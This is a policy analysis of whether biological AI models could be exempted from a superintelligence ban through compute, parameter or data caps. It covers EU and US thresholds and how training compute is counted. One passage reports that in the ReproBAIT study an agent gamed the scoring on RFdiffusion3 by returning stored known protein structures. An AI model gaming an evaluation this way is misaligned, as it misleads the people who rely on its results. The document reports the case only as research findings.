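AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) observes that developers have sometimes cited data filtering as a reason to publish a model's weights. A filtered model is a weaker starting point for misuse, but its safety depends on what others later train it on, and AISI doubts that the effects of filtering survive fine-tuning.

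### Models built on other models

Fine-tuning is already common in biology. Epoch AI found that 253 of the 1,196 models it examined, about one in five, started from an existing model. ESM2 was the most common base, with 58 models built on a version of it, followed by ProtBERT with 15 and AlphaFold2 and ProtGPT2 with seven each. Researchers use these fine-tuned models for tasks such as predicting what a protein does, where other molecules bind to it or how a mutation changes it.

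A derivative model inherits what its base model has learned, so training it takes little additional compute. Almost any derivative would stay below a cap that counted only this new training. Counting the base model's training too would be of limited help, because the commonly used base models are also small.

A derivative can also be more or less hazardous than its base model. Someone can take a model trained on general protein data and specialise it in viruses without changing its number of parameters, so an authority that has tested and exempted the base model knows little about the models others will build from it. In Epoch AI's database, 38 models used GISAID, a collection of influenza and coronavirus sequences that mainly serves pathogen research. Using such data is no sign of bad intent, since much of that research helps public health agencies follow outbreaks and design vaccines.

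### General agents that use small tools

Until recently, people needed programming experience and some knowledge of computational biology to get much out of a biological model. AI agents, which are language models that can plan a task and operate software to carry it out, are reducing that requirement. Teran (2026) reports in *AIxBio Horizon Scan* that maturing coding agents have lowered the barriers to computational biology. Richard Moulange of CLTR expects that researchers will soon send their questions to agents, which will run a set of narrow biological tools and explain the results in plain language, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*.

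An exemption has to consider who can operate a model, including through an agent. A protein model with no general ability may pose little risk while only specialists can operate it, but more once an agent can operate it for anyone. Zakaria likewise argues that a tool's technical complexity does not make it safe, and that connecting it to a general-purpose planner fundamentally changes the risk. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, concentrates on tools for biological design and experimental planning, especially when agents use them. It gives less attention to tools for harmless classification or quality control, a distinction by function that a size limit cannot make.

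Agents may also be able to rebuild a tool that its developer has kept private. *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026), a study by AISI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, gave four leading agents the abstract or full text of a paper about a biological tool, training data and 12 hours on a single graphics chip, but no internet access. The agents had to write and train a replacement, which the researchers scored on one function of the original. A score of 100% means that the replacement matched the original on that function.

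| Tool | Function scored | Best score with the full paper | Average cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A closed-source molecular design tool | Generating chemically valid molecules | 101.4% | $12.73 |
| ProteinMPNN | Choosing an amino acid sequence for a given protein shape | 112.5% | $19.22 |
| RFdiffusion3 | Generating new protein shapes | No clear success | $31.24 |

The scores above 100% are not evidence that the agents built better tools, because the agents optimised for one measure that the original developers had less reason to pursue. On RFdiffusion3, the most complex of the three, one agent scored highly by returning known protein structures from a stored list. Another reached 60%, but its structures almost entirely lacked a common feature of natural proteins.

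The test has several limitations. The researchers supplied the training data, which a person trying to copy a private tool might not have. Some agents may have remembered ProteinMPNN's published code, and an automated check found at least suggestive signs of this in 17 of 24 attempts. The time limit may also have contributed to the failures on RFdiffusion3, since the tool's own training code scored zero under the same conditions.

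Still, 12 hours on a chip of that class amounts to less than about 10^19 FLOP, a thousandth of the lowest threshold in the MIRI draft. A training run this small would fall below any compute limit designed for superintelligence. A ban on new general models would not necessarily remove the agents either. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused the task, but two of the four agents that attempted it have open weights, so people who have downloaded them could keep using them. One of the two, Kimi K3, reached 97.7% on ProteinMPNN in its best attempt.

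AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) warns that the ability to rebuild tools this way could undermine the access restrictions developers use to prevent misuse. If an exemption relies on such restrictions, how much detail and data the developer publishes may matter as much as whether it releases the model.

### The dispute over real-world risk

All these findings concern what models can do on a computer. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) reviewed the evidence then available and concluded that biological tools posed no immediate risk. They knew of no case in which anyone had misused one to cause real harm.

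They mainly argue that a design is only an early step. An attacker would still have to make the agent, test it and release it effectively, which takes equipment, materials and practical skill. Peppin and colleagues count new pathogens among the hardest cases, because creating one requires a well-resourced team with expertise in several technologies. They point out that even scientists in the Soviet biological weapons programme found it complicated to produce a new bacterial strain. They also doubt the tools, because predicted protein structures often worked less well than measured ones in drug design and data on harmful agents are scarce.

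Later work has weakened the doubts about the tools more than the argument about laboratories. Zakaria describes a project in which researchers used AI to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, then produced working viruses from them. Microsoft researchers also found that some AI-generated sequences could pass the screening that DNA manufacturers use to catch hazardous orders, which prompted work on better detection. But the researchers who made the viruses were experts with a laboratory, so their success is consistent with the view that laboratory work is the bottleneck.

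Newer evidence suggests that general AI may be easing this bottleneck. In a 2025 trial by the research organisation Active Site, language models did not help novices to do laboratory work. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined the participants' conversations and found that the models had frequently given incorrect advice. The novices were therefore held back by bad advice as well as by their lack of hands-on experience, and the advice had become more accurate by 2026.

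AISI found that non-experts using AI models were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus as those using only the internet, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also says that AI can give substantially more help with weapons development than the internet, but that larger studies need to confirm this.

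These studies tested language models, and none measured how much a small biological model adds to what an attacker could already do. Experts disagree on that question. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) cites some researchers who think today's biological tools are highly capable but unlikely to increase real-world risk, and others who think AI tools are very likely to help people develop biological or chemical weapons.

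The sceptical position gives little support to a scale cap either. If the difficulty of laboratory work prevents attacks, it does so whatever the size of the attacker's model. Peppin and colleagues criticise compute thresholds because small models can match larger ones and biological models use too little compute for such thresholds to be practical. They add that developers can manipulate the definition of a biological model, which often depends on the percentage of biological data in the model's training data. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (2024) instead called it an open question how well compute indicates the capability and risk of these tools.

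### Evidence that hazard grows with size

A study could show that a scale cap limits dangerous capability by comparing models of different sizes that share the same data and design. It would need to test a task closer to harmful use than general protein prediction, and to fine-tune each model so that weak elicitation did not hide its abilities. Performance would also have to keep improving at sizes above the cap. The most persuasive version would measure how much each model helped people complete a harmless laboratory task that required the same skills as the harmful use.

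The experiment by Maiwald and colleagues comes closest to isolating the effect of size. It held data and design constant, and skill on viral proteins rose with size. But the researchers trained only one model for each combination of size and data, and they stopped at 3 billion parameters. They also caution that their tests measure skill on viral proteins, not the ability to cause harm, and that no benchmark yet converts one into the other for protein models. Their results support the idea that size contributes to hazard, but only within a range far below any cap high enough to exempt useful scientific models.

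ReproBAIT offers a weaker hint, since the agents failed on the most complex tool. If hazardous abilities required equally complex tools, those abilities might be harder to copy. But Muthupandiyan and colleagues tested only three tools, and their complexity score combined training compute with model design, code and data processing.

Evidence of this kind is scarce partly because few developers test for dangerous capabilities. Only 2.3% of the models in Epoch AI's database had any reported risk-related evaluation, and about two thirds of those were frontier language models. Without test results for both small and large biological models, nobody can compare their risks.

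RAND Europe and CLTR could provide part of the answer without identifying any of the 57 tools they rated. They have already published the relationship between the tools' capability and accessibility this way. Doing the same for parameter count and training compute would show whether the Red tools are larger than the others.

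## Choosing what to limit and where to set the number

The drafter of a scale cap has to decide what to limit before choosing a number. The usual choices are training compute and parameter count, but a clause could also limit the hardware a developer uses or the kind of data in the training set.

### What each limit measures

Developers can estimate training compute before a run starts, and *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) notes that a cloud provider can check how much a customer used without seeing the customer's model or data. But training compute leaves out later improvements to the model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists extra computation while the model is in use, distillation (training a small model to imitate a larger one) and fine-tuning, which typically takes less than 1% of the original compute. A regulator could try to count computation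 during use as well, but the limit would then depend on how each person used the model, which *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) considers much harder to govern.

A parameter count is simpler because the developer fixes it when designing the model, and an inspector with the finished model can count the parameters even if training records are missing. However, Heim and Koessler note that some designs add many parameters without a matching gain in ability, because they use only part of the network on each input. Developers can also remove parameters after training with little loss, so they could trim a model slightly over the cap to fit. A parameter cap also doesn't limit the amount of training data. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, gives the example of Aya 23, a language model with 8 billion parameters that easily outperforms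 the older BLOOM, which has 176 billion.

A hardware limit would restrict the number or type of chips in a training run. Inspectors can count chips before training begins, and *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes confining such controls to specialised AI chips. However, a chip limit restricts the speed of training but not the total compute, so a developer with only sixteen H100 chips could still reach 10^24 FLOP in two years. The limit also loosens as chips improve, because developers can train much larger models on the same number of chips. Hardware records are therefore more useful for checking a compute limit than for enforcing a separate hardware limit.

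The kind of training data most directly affects what a biological model learns. Developers know what they plan to use before training, but an inspector can confirm it only by examining the dataset, which a company may want to keep secret. Later users can add other data through fine-tuning. Hooker also warns that a user could include sensitive biological data in a model's input, which adds nothing to its training compute. A rule about pathogen data also does not limit general capability. To limit that, a drafter would have to restrict text and computer code instead.

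Heim and Koessler think capability tests indicate risk better than any of these quantities, but a laboratory needs to know whether it may begin training before it has a model to test.

### The numbers already in law

The best-known limit for biology comes from US Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump rescinded in January 2025. The order set a general threshold and a much lower one for models trained on "primarily biological sequence data". The EU uses several numbers in its 2024 AI Act and in the European Commission's 2025 guidelines.

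| Rule | Number | Effect of exceeding it | Biological models above the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, general | 10^26 operations | Developer reports its plans, security measures and safety test results | None known |
| Executive Order 14110, biology | 10^23 operations, with mainly biological sequence data | The same reports | A few, including xTrimoPGLM-100B |
| AI Act, Recital 98 | At least 1 billion parameters, with large-scale training on unlabelled data | Suggests that the model is general-purpose | Many, including every size of ESM3 |
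| Commission guidelines | 10^23 FLOP and the ability to generate language | Indicates that the model is general-purpose | Only models that also handle text |
| AI Act, Article 51(2) | 10^25 FLOP | A general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk | None known |

Exceeding any of these numbers is not in itself prohibited. A provider whose model poses systemic risk must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Under Article 52(2), it can try to show that a model above 10^25 FLOP does not pose such a risk. Using one of these figures as a cap in an exemption from a ban has a much harsher effect, because a model that exceeds the cap loses its exemption and may become illegal.

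Hooker observes that neither the US nor the EU explained why it chose its general threshold over a smaller or larger one. The biological limit applied to very few models. In 2024, Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* identified one model clearly above it, the protein model xTrimoPGLM-100B, trained with about 6 × 10^23 operations, and more than a dozen others within a factor of ten of it. Later that year, GovAI counted three models above the limit, adding ESM3 and the language model Galactica, whose training data included protein and gene databases. Hooker suspects that the limit was too low, because the models that exceeded or approached it did not seem clearly riskier than earlier ones.

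Galactica shows a weakness in the word "primarily". It was trained with more than 10^23 operations, but most of its training data were not biological, so the lower limit probably did not apply to it. Epoch AI calculated that a model trained with 10^25 FLOP could use all of the roughly 7 billion known protein sequences without biological data making up most of its training set. Its developer would not have had to report it unless training reached 10^26 operations.

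The executive order gave developers a reason to keep the biological share of their data below half, whereas an exemption for biology would give them a reason to push it above half. A company could add protein sequences to a general-purpose model's training data until the model qualified. If 60% of the data in a 10^24 FLOP run were protein sequences, the remaining 40% would account for about 4 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly the compute used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Drafters can close this loophole by limiting the absolute amount of training on general text and code as well as its share.

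### Why ESM3 may escape the EU rules

The AI Act's systemic-risk duties apply only to models that first count as general-purpose. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* argues that these duties should apply to ESM3, because it could make several steps in developing a biological weapon easier, but that they do not seem to apply under the current rules.

The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. It does not specify whether a wide range of tasks within biology is enough. Recital 98 supports including ESM3, whose smallest version has 1.4 billion parameters, but the examples in Recital 99 are models that work with text, audio, images or video, which suggests excluding it.

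The Commission's guidelines settle the doubt in favor of exclusion by requiring that a model be able to generate language. The Commission reasons that models can use language to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and that no other kind of output gives them such a wide range of abilities. ESM3 works with the sequences, structures and functions of proteins, so it does not qualify at any size if "language" means human language, as the guidelines' reference to speech suggests.

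*The Case for ESM3* gives the training compute of the smallest version as 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP, which looks wrong. The common estimate of six operations per parameter per token gives only about 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP for 1.4 billion parameters and 771 billion tokens. The higher figure probably belongs to the largest version, which has 98 billion parameters. The error matters because the smallest version is the one anyone can download. If the Commission dropped the language requirement but kept the 10^23 FLOP guideline, as one of the proposed remedies would allow, that version would probably still fall outside it.

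Under Article 51(1)(b), the Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. The criteria in Annex XIII include biological sequences as a type of input and output. But this power, too, covers only general-purpose models, so *The Case for ESM3* proposes that the Commission interpret "generality" broadly enough to include ESM3 and then designate it. Amending the Act so that designation no longer depends on general-purpose status would be slower but more robust.

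The broad interpretation can be challenged. GovAI's 2024 analysis, written before the guidelines, found it implausible that the definition covered specialised biological tools, because even the versatile ones do far less than a chatbot. Some potentially risky tools perform only a few tasks and would not qualify under any reading of "generality". The Act also exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research, but it is unclear how this applies to a model that anyone can download and use for another purpose. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

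A language criterion makes more sense for a superintelligence ban than for the EU rules. It fails in the EU case because the concern there is dangerous capability, which a model can have without generating language. A superintelligence ban could deny automatic exemption to any model that generates human language or computer code, whatever its size. That would exclude most general systems falsely labelled as biological, along with some legitimate models that combine text and protein data, which would need individual approval.

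### High caps, low caps and harmless work

Epoch AI's 2026 database shows that the range of useful caps is narrow. Its largest specialised models include Evo 2, with 40 billion parameters, and an xTrimo model with 100 billion, but the highest estimates of training compute are only about 10^24 FLOP. The table shows some of the models that successively lower caps would catch.

| Cap on training compute | Biological models above it |
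|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | None known |
| 10^24 FLOP | Probably the largest ESM3, by a small margin |
| 10^23 FLOP | Also xTrimoPGLM-100B and the 6-billion-parameter ESMC |
| 10^22 FLOP | Also the largest ESM2, ProtBERT, the Nucleotide Transformer (a DNA model) and the two smaller ESMC models |
| 10^21 FLOP | Also the largest models in the data-filtering experiment by Maiwald and colleagues and, by the estimate above, the open version of ESM3 |

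A cap of 10^25 FLOP would exclude only leading general-purpose models labelled as biological. To limit dangerous capability as well, the cap would have to be far lower. The agents in the ReproBAIT study rebuilt two biological design tools using less than about 10^19 FLOP for each. A cap at that level would exclude every model in the table and probably a great many ordinary university projects.

*Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) examines a similar problem with digital harms. Puri, a researcher at RAND, estimated the compute needed to run disinformation, phishing, voice-cloning and deepfake campaigns with models of fewer than 30 billion parameters. Ten Nvidia V100s, older chips that together cost a few thousand dollars, would be more than enough for any of them. Puri then measured the compute used by five ordinary workloads: object recognition for self-driving cars, protein structure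 prediction, transcribing customer calls, spam detection and training a recommendation system. Each needed more compute than any of the harmful campaigns. With the compute for one typical biomedical experiment, a person could generate hundreds of millions of synthetic images, words or other pieces of content.

A limit strict enough to stop the campaigns would therefore stop the protein research first. The study's findings do not apply directly to a scale cap, because the study mostly measured the compute needed to run models, whereas a scale cap counts training compute. It also covered no biological attacks. But it shows that harmful work can need less compute than legitimate work, in which case no single limit can block the harmful work and still allow the legitimate work.

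A general compute limit can also cover harmless weather models. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model trained specifically to model weather patterns or physical systems does not count as general-purpose, regardless of its size. The MIRI draft has no such exclusion, so a weather model above the draft's upper limit would need an exemption.

Separate caps for each field would fit better, because fields differ in how much compute they need. Hooker warns that governments would then have to get several numbers right instead of one. Heim and Koessler suggest asking of any field whether risk rises strongly with compute and how many developers the limit would affect. On both counts, a compute limit suits biology poorly. The evidence that ability grows with model size is mixed, and specialised biological tools need so little compute that many organisations can afford to build them. GovAI put the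 hardware cost of training xTrimoPGLM-100B at around $1 million. Universities produce most of the models in Epoch AI's database, and few of them have the compliance staff of a large AI company.

A high cap is easier to set in biology than elsewhere, partly because the largest biological models appear to be growing more slowly. For general-purpose AI, the number of models above a fixed threshold rises quickly. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected that 165 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Biological models seemed to be growing just as fast in 2024, when Epoch AI found that their training compute had increased eight- to tenfold a year. GovAI calculated that at this pace the hardware for a leading model would cost about $400 million in 2026, and expected growth to slow. Growth has apparently slowed, as the top of the range in Epoch AI's 2026 data is about 10^24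 FLOP, less than twice the figure for xTrimoPGLM-100B in 2023. Companies may have larger undisclosed models, but a cap of 10^25 FLOP would still leave known biological models a tenfold margin.

### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds as an initial filter. Models that exceed the threshold get a closer look, and tests of their capabilities then determine which restrictions they need. Hooker concludes that thresholds in their current form are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". The two positions overlap, since neither treats compute as a sufficient measure of danger. Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker overlooks the thresholds' limited role as a filter and misdescribes the laws that use them.

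The practical argument for compute thresholds holds for single-field models, because compute is as easy to estimate and check for a protein model as for a language model. The claim that compute tracks risk is much weaker in biology. A threshold is a useful filter only if most models below it are harmless. That is a reasonable assumption for general-purpose AI, where small models tend to be less capable, but a small biological model trained on hazardous data could be dangerous and still fall below the threshold. Heim and Koessler are unsure whether compute thresholds make sense in biology at all, because there has been little research on scaling in biology and data quality matters much more there.

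Hooker's strongest points for an exemption concern what a FLOP count leaves out. Two models with the same total can differ greatly in risk if only one has had safety training. The laws also do not specify whether the count covers one model or a whole system, which matters when a language model uses several small biological tools. Some of Hooker's other evidence applies less well to scientific models. The many small models that outperform large ones are language models ranked on general tests, and techniques such as having a model reason step by step in words do not apply to a model that outputs only proteins. Such models can still benefit from extra computation when they are run, as Biohub found with ESMFold2.

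The two sides also differ over what should replace a fixed number. Hooker recommends an index that combines several measures of risk, and a threshold that moves automatically to a set percentile of each year's models. A percentile would adapt to biology without anyone guessing the right FLOP figure. But it would always catch some models, even in a year when none was dangerous. A laboratory also could not know in advance whether its model would exceed the threshold, which is a serious drawback if exceeding it is a crime.

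Drafters can settle much of this with Heim and Koessler's principle that cruder measures should trigger lighter duties and stricter duties should have higher thresholds. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) takes a similar view. If a threshold only requires registration, a mistake means extra paperwork for some companies. Rules that restrict how developers may deploy a model need careful cost-benefit analysis and criteria that officials can revise.

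The principle suggests setting two thresholds for an exemption. The exemption would no longer apply to models above a high cap, such as 10^25 FLOP. Exceeding a much lower threshold would trigger only a duty to report the model or submit it for testing. Some hazardous models would fall below even the lower threshold, so the exemption also needs a trigger based on something other than size.

### Combining compute with data

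*AI and biosecurity*, a 2024 *Science* article by Bloomfield, Pannu and colleagues, led by researchers at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, proposed requiring a government safety evaluation before a model's release in either of two cases. The first is when the developer used very large computing resources, for example more than 10^26 operations, on very large quantities of biological data. The second is when the developer used less compute on especially sensitive data that are not widely accessible, such as new data linking the genes of viruses to their ability to spread.

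The compute alternative would not apply to any known specialised model, since the largest used about a hundredth of the 10^26 operations required. It might apply to a leading language model trained on enough biological data. In biology, the rule would therefore depend almost entirely on the data alternative, for which the article gives no compute figure. A drafter would have to add one or set no compute minimum. The data alternative would also miss a model trained only on public virus sequences, because it covers only data that is "not widely accessible".

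The proposal attaches a moderate consequence to this trigger, which suits the trigger's imprecision. An evaluation would not by itself restrict a model, and officials would start from a presumption in favour of openness. Bloomfield and colleagues also want regulators to have some freedom to update the definition as the technology changes. They mention that systems able to run laboratory experiments on their own might need evaluation even without training on biological data.

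A statute that uses data as a trigger has to define which data are sensitive. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDL), based on what a model could learn from each kind of data.

| Level | What the data could teach a model | Proposed control on access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not listed below, which covers the vast majority of biological data | None, though monitoring is optional |
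| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants or fungi | Managed access |
| BDL-2 | Traits such as host range in virus families that could cause pandemics in animals | Verified identity |
| BDL-3 | Traits such as transmissibility in virus families likely to infect people | Approval of the intended use |
| BDL-4 | Enhanced forms of such traits in families likely to cause human pandemics | Screening in advance |

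The proposal is meant to control access to newly created data, not existing public data. An exemption's condition would apply to the model rather than the dataset, so it could require developers to declare any training on data above a chosen level, whether the data is new or already public. A model trained on BDL-3 data would then need a capability test regardless of its parameter count. The same rule could cover fine-tuning, which a compute trigger would almost always miss.

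Choosing the level involves the same trade-off as choosing a FLOP figure. According to Epoch AI's 2024 report, about 2% of the entries in UniProtKB, a standard protein database, are viral. A trigger at BDL-1 would therefore cover almost any protein model trained on the whole database, including many with no special connection to pathogens. A trigger at BDL-3 would be much narrower. But the framework assumes that a model can learn about a trait only from data about it, and *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* acknowledges that several models already predict how well viruses will thrive from sequences alone. If that approach keeps improving, a developer could reach a BDL-3 capability with BDL-1 data. A drafter could reduce the problem by also capping the share of viral data, which would separate general protein models from those that specialise in viruses.

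The proposed controls would make a data trigger easier to verify. At the top two levels, researchers would bring their code to a secure computing facility instead of downloading the data. The facility would log their access and stop them from taking away the raw weights of models trained on the most hazardous material. A regulator could compare these logs with developers' declarations. For data that are already public, the regulator would have to rely on the declarations and inspections.

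The definitions are not yet precise enough for a statute. Each of the upper four levels covers data "reasonably anticipated" to enable a certain kind of learning. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* criticises existing US research rules for using the same phrase, because it leaves non-experts to apply a vague standard. It proposes that an independent Pathogen Data Board write objective rules, with guaranteed deadlines for decisions and a right of appeal. Until such a board exists, a drafter who refers to the levels would need to add an annex listing the virus families, types of data and quantities that count.

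## Counting the compute and keeping the limit current

A scale cap in FLOP needs a clear rule for counting FLOP. A short formula gives a good estimate for most current models, and drafters can also use it to check published figures.

### The standard formula

For a dense transformer, the usual estimate is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A transformer, the network design behind most language models and protein language models, is dense if it uses all its parameters on every token. To make a prediction, the model multiplies by each parameter once and adds the result to a running total, which takes two operations per parameter for each token. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, for a total of about six. This count leaves out the work of comparing the tokens in an input with one another, which is minor for typical proteins but can become significant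 for very long stretches of DNA.

The European Commission's AI Office (2025) accepts this formula in an annex to the guidelines on general-purpose models. The annex also allows a hardware-based estimate, which multiplies the number of chips, the seconds of use, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. In one example, an image model took 200,000 chip-hours on chips that could perform 300 trillion operations per second. At half of peak speed, that comes to about 10^23 FLOP. A regulator can ask for both estimates and investigate if they disagree. *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) includes this kind of cross-check as a way to verify a declared total.

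### Checking the ESM3 figure

*Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model* (Hayes, Rao and colleagues, 2024), which introduced ESM3, reports that the model "at its largest scale" has 98 billion parameters and was trained with 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP. The formula then implies 1.07 × 10^24 ÷ (6 × 98 × 10^9), or about 1.8 trillion training tokens.

*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* assigns the same compute to the smallest version, which has 1.4 billion parameters. To use that much compute, this version would have had to process about 127 trillion tokens, or 165 passes through the 771 billion unique tokens in the full training set. The supplement that Hayes and colleagues (2025) published with the final paper in *Science* settles whether it did.

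| ESM3 version | Parameters | Tokens processed | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, used to study scaling | 1.4 billion | About 80 billion | 6.7 × 10^20 FLOP |
| Small, trained for longer | 1.4 billion | About 320 billion | 2.7 × 10^21 FLOP |
| Medium | 7.7 billion | About 550 billion | 2.5 × 10^22 FLOP |
| Large | 98.5 billion | About 1.8 trillion | 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP |

The version that anyone can download belongs in the second row, because it was trained for up to 200,000 steps, the length given for that row. Its training compute was therefore about 2.7 × 10^21 FLOP. The rough estimate of 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP, based on 771 billion tokens, is too high by more than a factor of two because the small model was trained on only part of the data.

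It is easy to apply a figure for the whole ESM3 family to a single version. EvolutionaryScale, which originally developed ESM3, advertises 10^24 FLOP for the family as a whole. Biohub's *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1* describes the downloadable version but repeats the full dataset's 771 billion tokens. *The Case for ESM3* argues that even the smallest version exceeds the EU's 10^23 FLOP guideline tenfold, but that version falls below the guideline by a factor of about 37.

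A regulator could make the same error with an exemption by applying the largest model's compute total to the whole family. The large ESM3 model slightly exceeds the upper limit in the MIRI draft treaty, but the downloadable version used about 400 times less compute and would need no approval. A clause should require a separate compute total for every version that a developer trains or releases.

### What the total should include

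The token count has to include repeats. The AI Office's annex describes a language model with 2.6 billion parameters whose developer passed 61 billion tokens through it 164 times. The model therefore processed about 10 trillion tokens, which gives 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Counting each token once would give only about 10^21 FLOP.

Six further choices need a rule in the text of the exemption.

| Issue | Rule | Gap it closes |
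|---|---|---|
| Numerical precision | Count every operation equally, whether integer or floating-point | Cheaper arithmetic would lower the total for the same training |
| Fine-tuning | Add all later training to the original total | A model could grow well past the cap after its first approval |
| Derived models | Include the compute behind any weights the developer reuses, merges or expands | A model built on a strong base would look small |
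| Generated training data | Include the compute that produced private data, even discarded samples | Work could move from training into data production |
| Runs in several parts | Follow the weights across stages, sites and companies | Several small runs could build one large model |
| Sparse models | Count the operations performed for a compute cap, and all parameters for a parameter cap | One choice of parameter count could serve both caps, although it suits only one |

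Numerical precision matters because modern training often uses low-precision arithmetic to save time. ESM3's developers mixed 8-bit, 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic. The EU guidelines count operations at all of these precisions equally, and the American executive order of 2023 counted integer operations as well. An inspector who works from hardware records also needs the chip's peak speed at the precision the run used, because a chip that supports 8-bit arithmetic typically performs about twice as many operations per second in 8-bit as in 16-bit.

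The AI Office accepts an error of 30% in compute estimates. A developer that had used 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore report about 8.2 × 10^23 in good faith and appear to be under a cap of 10^24. That tolerance is reasonable when crossing a threshold only requires a notification, but in a ban with prison sentences, the clause should specify whether the estimate or the top of its error range has to stay below the cap.

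#### Later training and reused models

Some proposals count fine-tuning only when it is large. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) would count it once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute, because they find that fine-tuning that used 14.4% of that compute produced a statistically significant gain of about 2% in language-model performance. The EU guidelines treat the use of one third of the original compute as a sign that whoever modified the model has taken on a provider's duties, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*.

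Neither percentage suits a scale cap. A developer already has to keep training records, so adding all fine-tuning compute to the total takes little extra work and avoids disputes over where one round ends and the next begins. Doing so will rarely push a biological model over a high cap, so it does not replace a trigger based on data.

Reusing weights can change the total much more. According to Biohub's *ESMC 6B*, developers trained the structure predictor ESMFold2 on top of the 6-billion-parameter ESMC model without changing ESMC's parameters. The AI Office's rule would add the 2.37 × 10^23 FLOP used to train ESMC to ESMFold2's total, however little compute the extra training took. A similar rule can cover expansion, in which a developer trains a small model and then adds parameters to it. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that expansion saves 20–76% of the compute, and want regulators to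 count the compute used in each stage and also allow for the saving.

The compute behind a distilled model is harder to count, because the new model learns from a larger model's outputs without taking over its weights. The AI Office leaves out the compute used to train the larger model. Pistillo and Villalobos would instead assume that reusing a model in such ways can reduce the compute needed by up to a factor of ten, so a regulator would treat a distilled model trained with 10^24 FLOP as if it might have used 10^25. They acknowledge that such estimates are imprecise, because they come from experiments not designed to measure savings.

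For a domain exemption, the kind of parent model matters more than the multiplier. A small protein model distilled from a larger protein model is still a protein model, but one that learned from a general language model may have acquired general abilities. A clause could require developers to name every parent and withhold automatic exemption if any of them falls under the ban. California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, used a related idea. Its category of "covered model derivative" included lightly fine-tuned copies and copies combined with other software, so a derivative's link to a large model mattered more than the compute added later.

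#### Data, stages and unused parameters

ESM3 illustrates the problem with generated data. Its developers trained a separate model with 200 million parameters to write new amino acid sequences for known and predicted protein structures. During ESM3's training, those structures were paired with generated sequences 50% of the time. If the generated sequences were private, the AI Office's rule would count the compute used to produce them. The generating model was small, so this would probably add little to the total for the largest version of ESM3.

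ESM3 also learned from public databases of structures that AlphaFold and an earlier ESM system had predicted. The annex excludes the compute used to generate public data, since a developer may be unable to tell generated data from the rest. The exclusion makes sense for data that someone else produced, but a clause could still count the compute that the developer or a partner used to generate data, even if they later published that data.

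Training in stages is normal, so a clause that limits "a training run" without defining one will cause disputes. MultiMolecule's *ESMC-6B* describes a first stage of a million steps on short sequences, followed by 500,000 steps on longer ones. For the largest ESM3 model, the developers added information about species in the last 30,000 of 430,000 steps. A cumulative rule counts all the stages of a model's training together, even if a second company carries out the later stage.

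ProGen3, the protein generator with 46 billion parameters, is a sparse model, which means it uses only some of its parameters to process each token. Applying the formula for dense models to all 46 billion parameters and its 1.5 trillion training tokens gives about 4 × 10^23 FLOP, but most of those operations never took place. A compute cap should use the lower, actual total, while a parameter cap should include all 46 billion because the parameters that one token does not use still hold things the model has learned.

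#### What to leave out

The AI Office excludes evaluations, failed experiments and arithmetic that a developer repeats only to save memory from its compute count. Excluding evaluations is especially important for an exemption that depends on reassessment, because otherwise a developer that tested its model thoroughly would have less compute left under the cap than one that barely tested it.

Erben and colleagues recommend counting all compute that directly contributes to changes in the deployed model's parameters, apart from a list of specific exclusions. Listing exclusions is safer than listing inclusions because a new training method would count until officials decided otherwise.

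Such a total excludes computation during use. Pistillo and Villalobos want regulators to consider it because increasing it 100 to 1,000 times can usually make up for about 100 times less training. They drew these figures from language models, and the effect varies in biology. ESM3 predicted structures equally well in a single pass and step by step, whereas extra computation improves ESMFold2. A fixed conversion rate between training and use would therefore be wrong for at least one of these models. The clause could require a developer to report the most computation it used in any test and let the examiners judge how much it matters.

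### Why a fixed limit ages

Even a well-defined compute total becomes a worse guide over time. As spending on computation grows, more models cross a fixed limit, and better methods make the models below it more capable.

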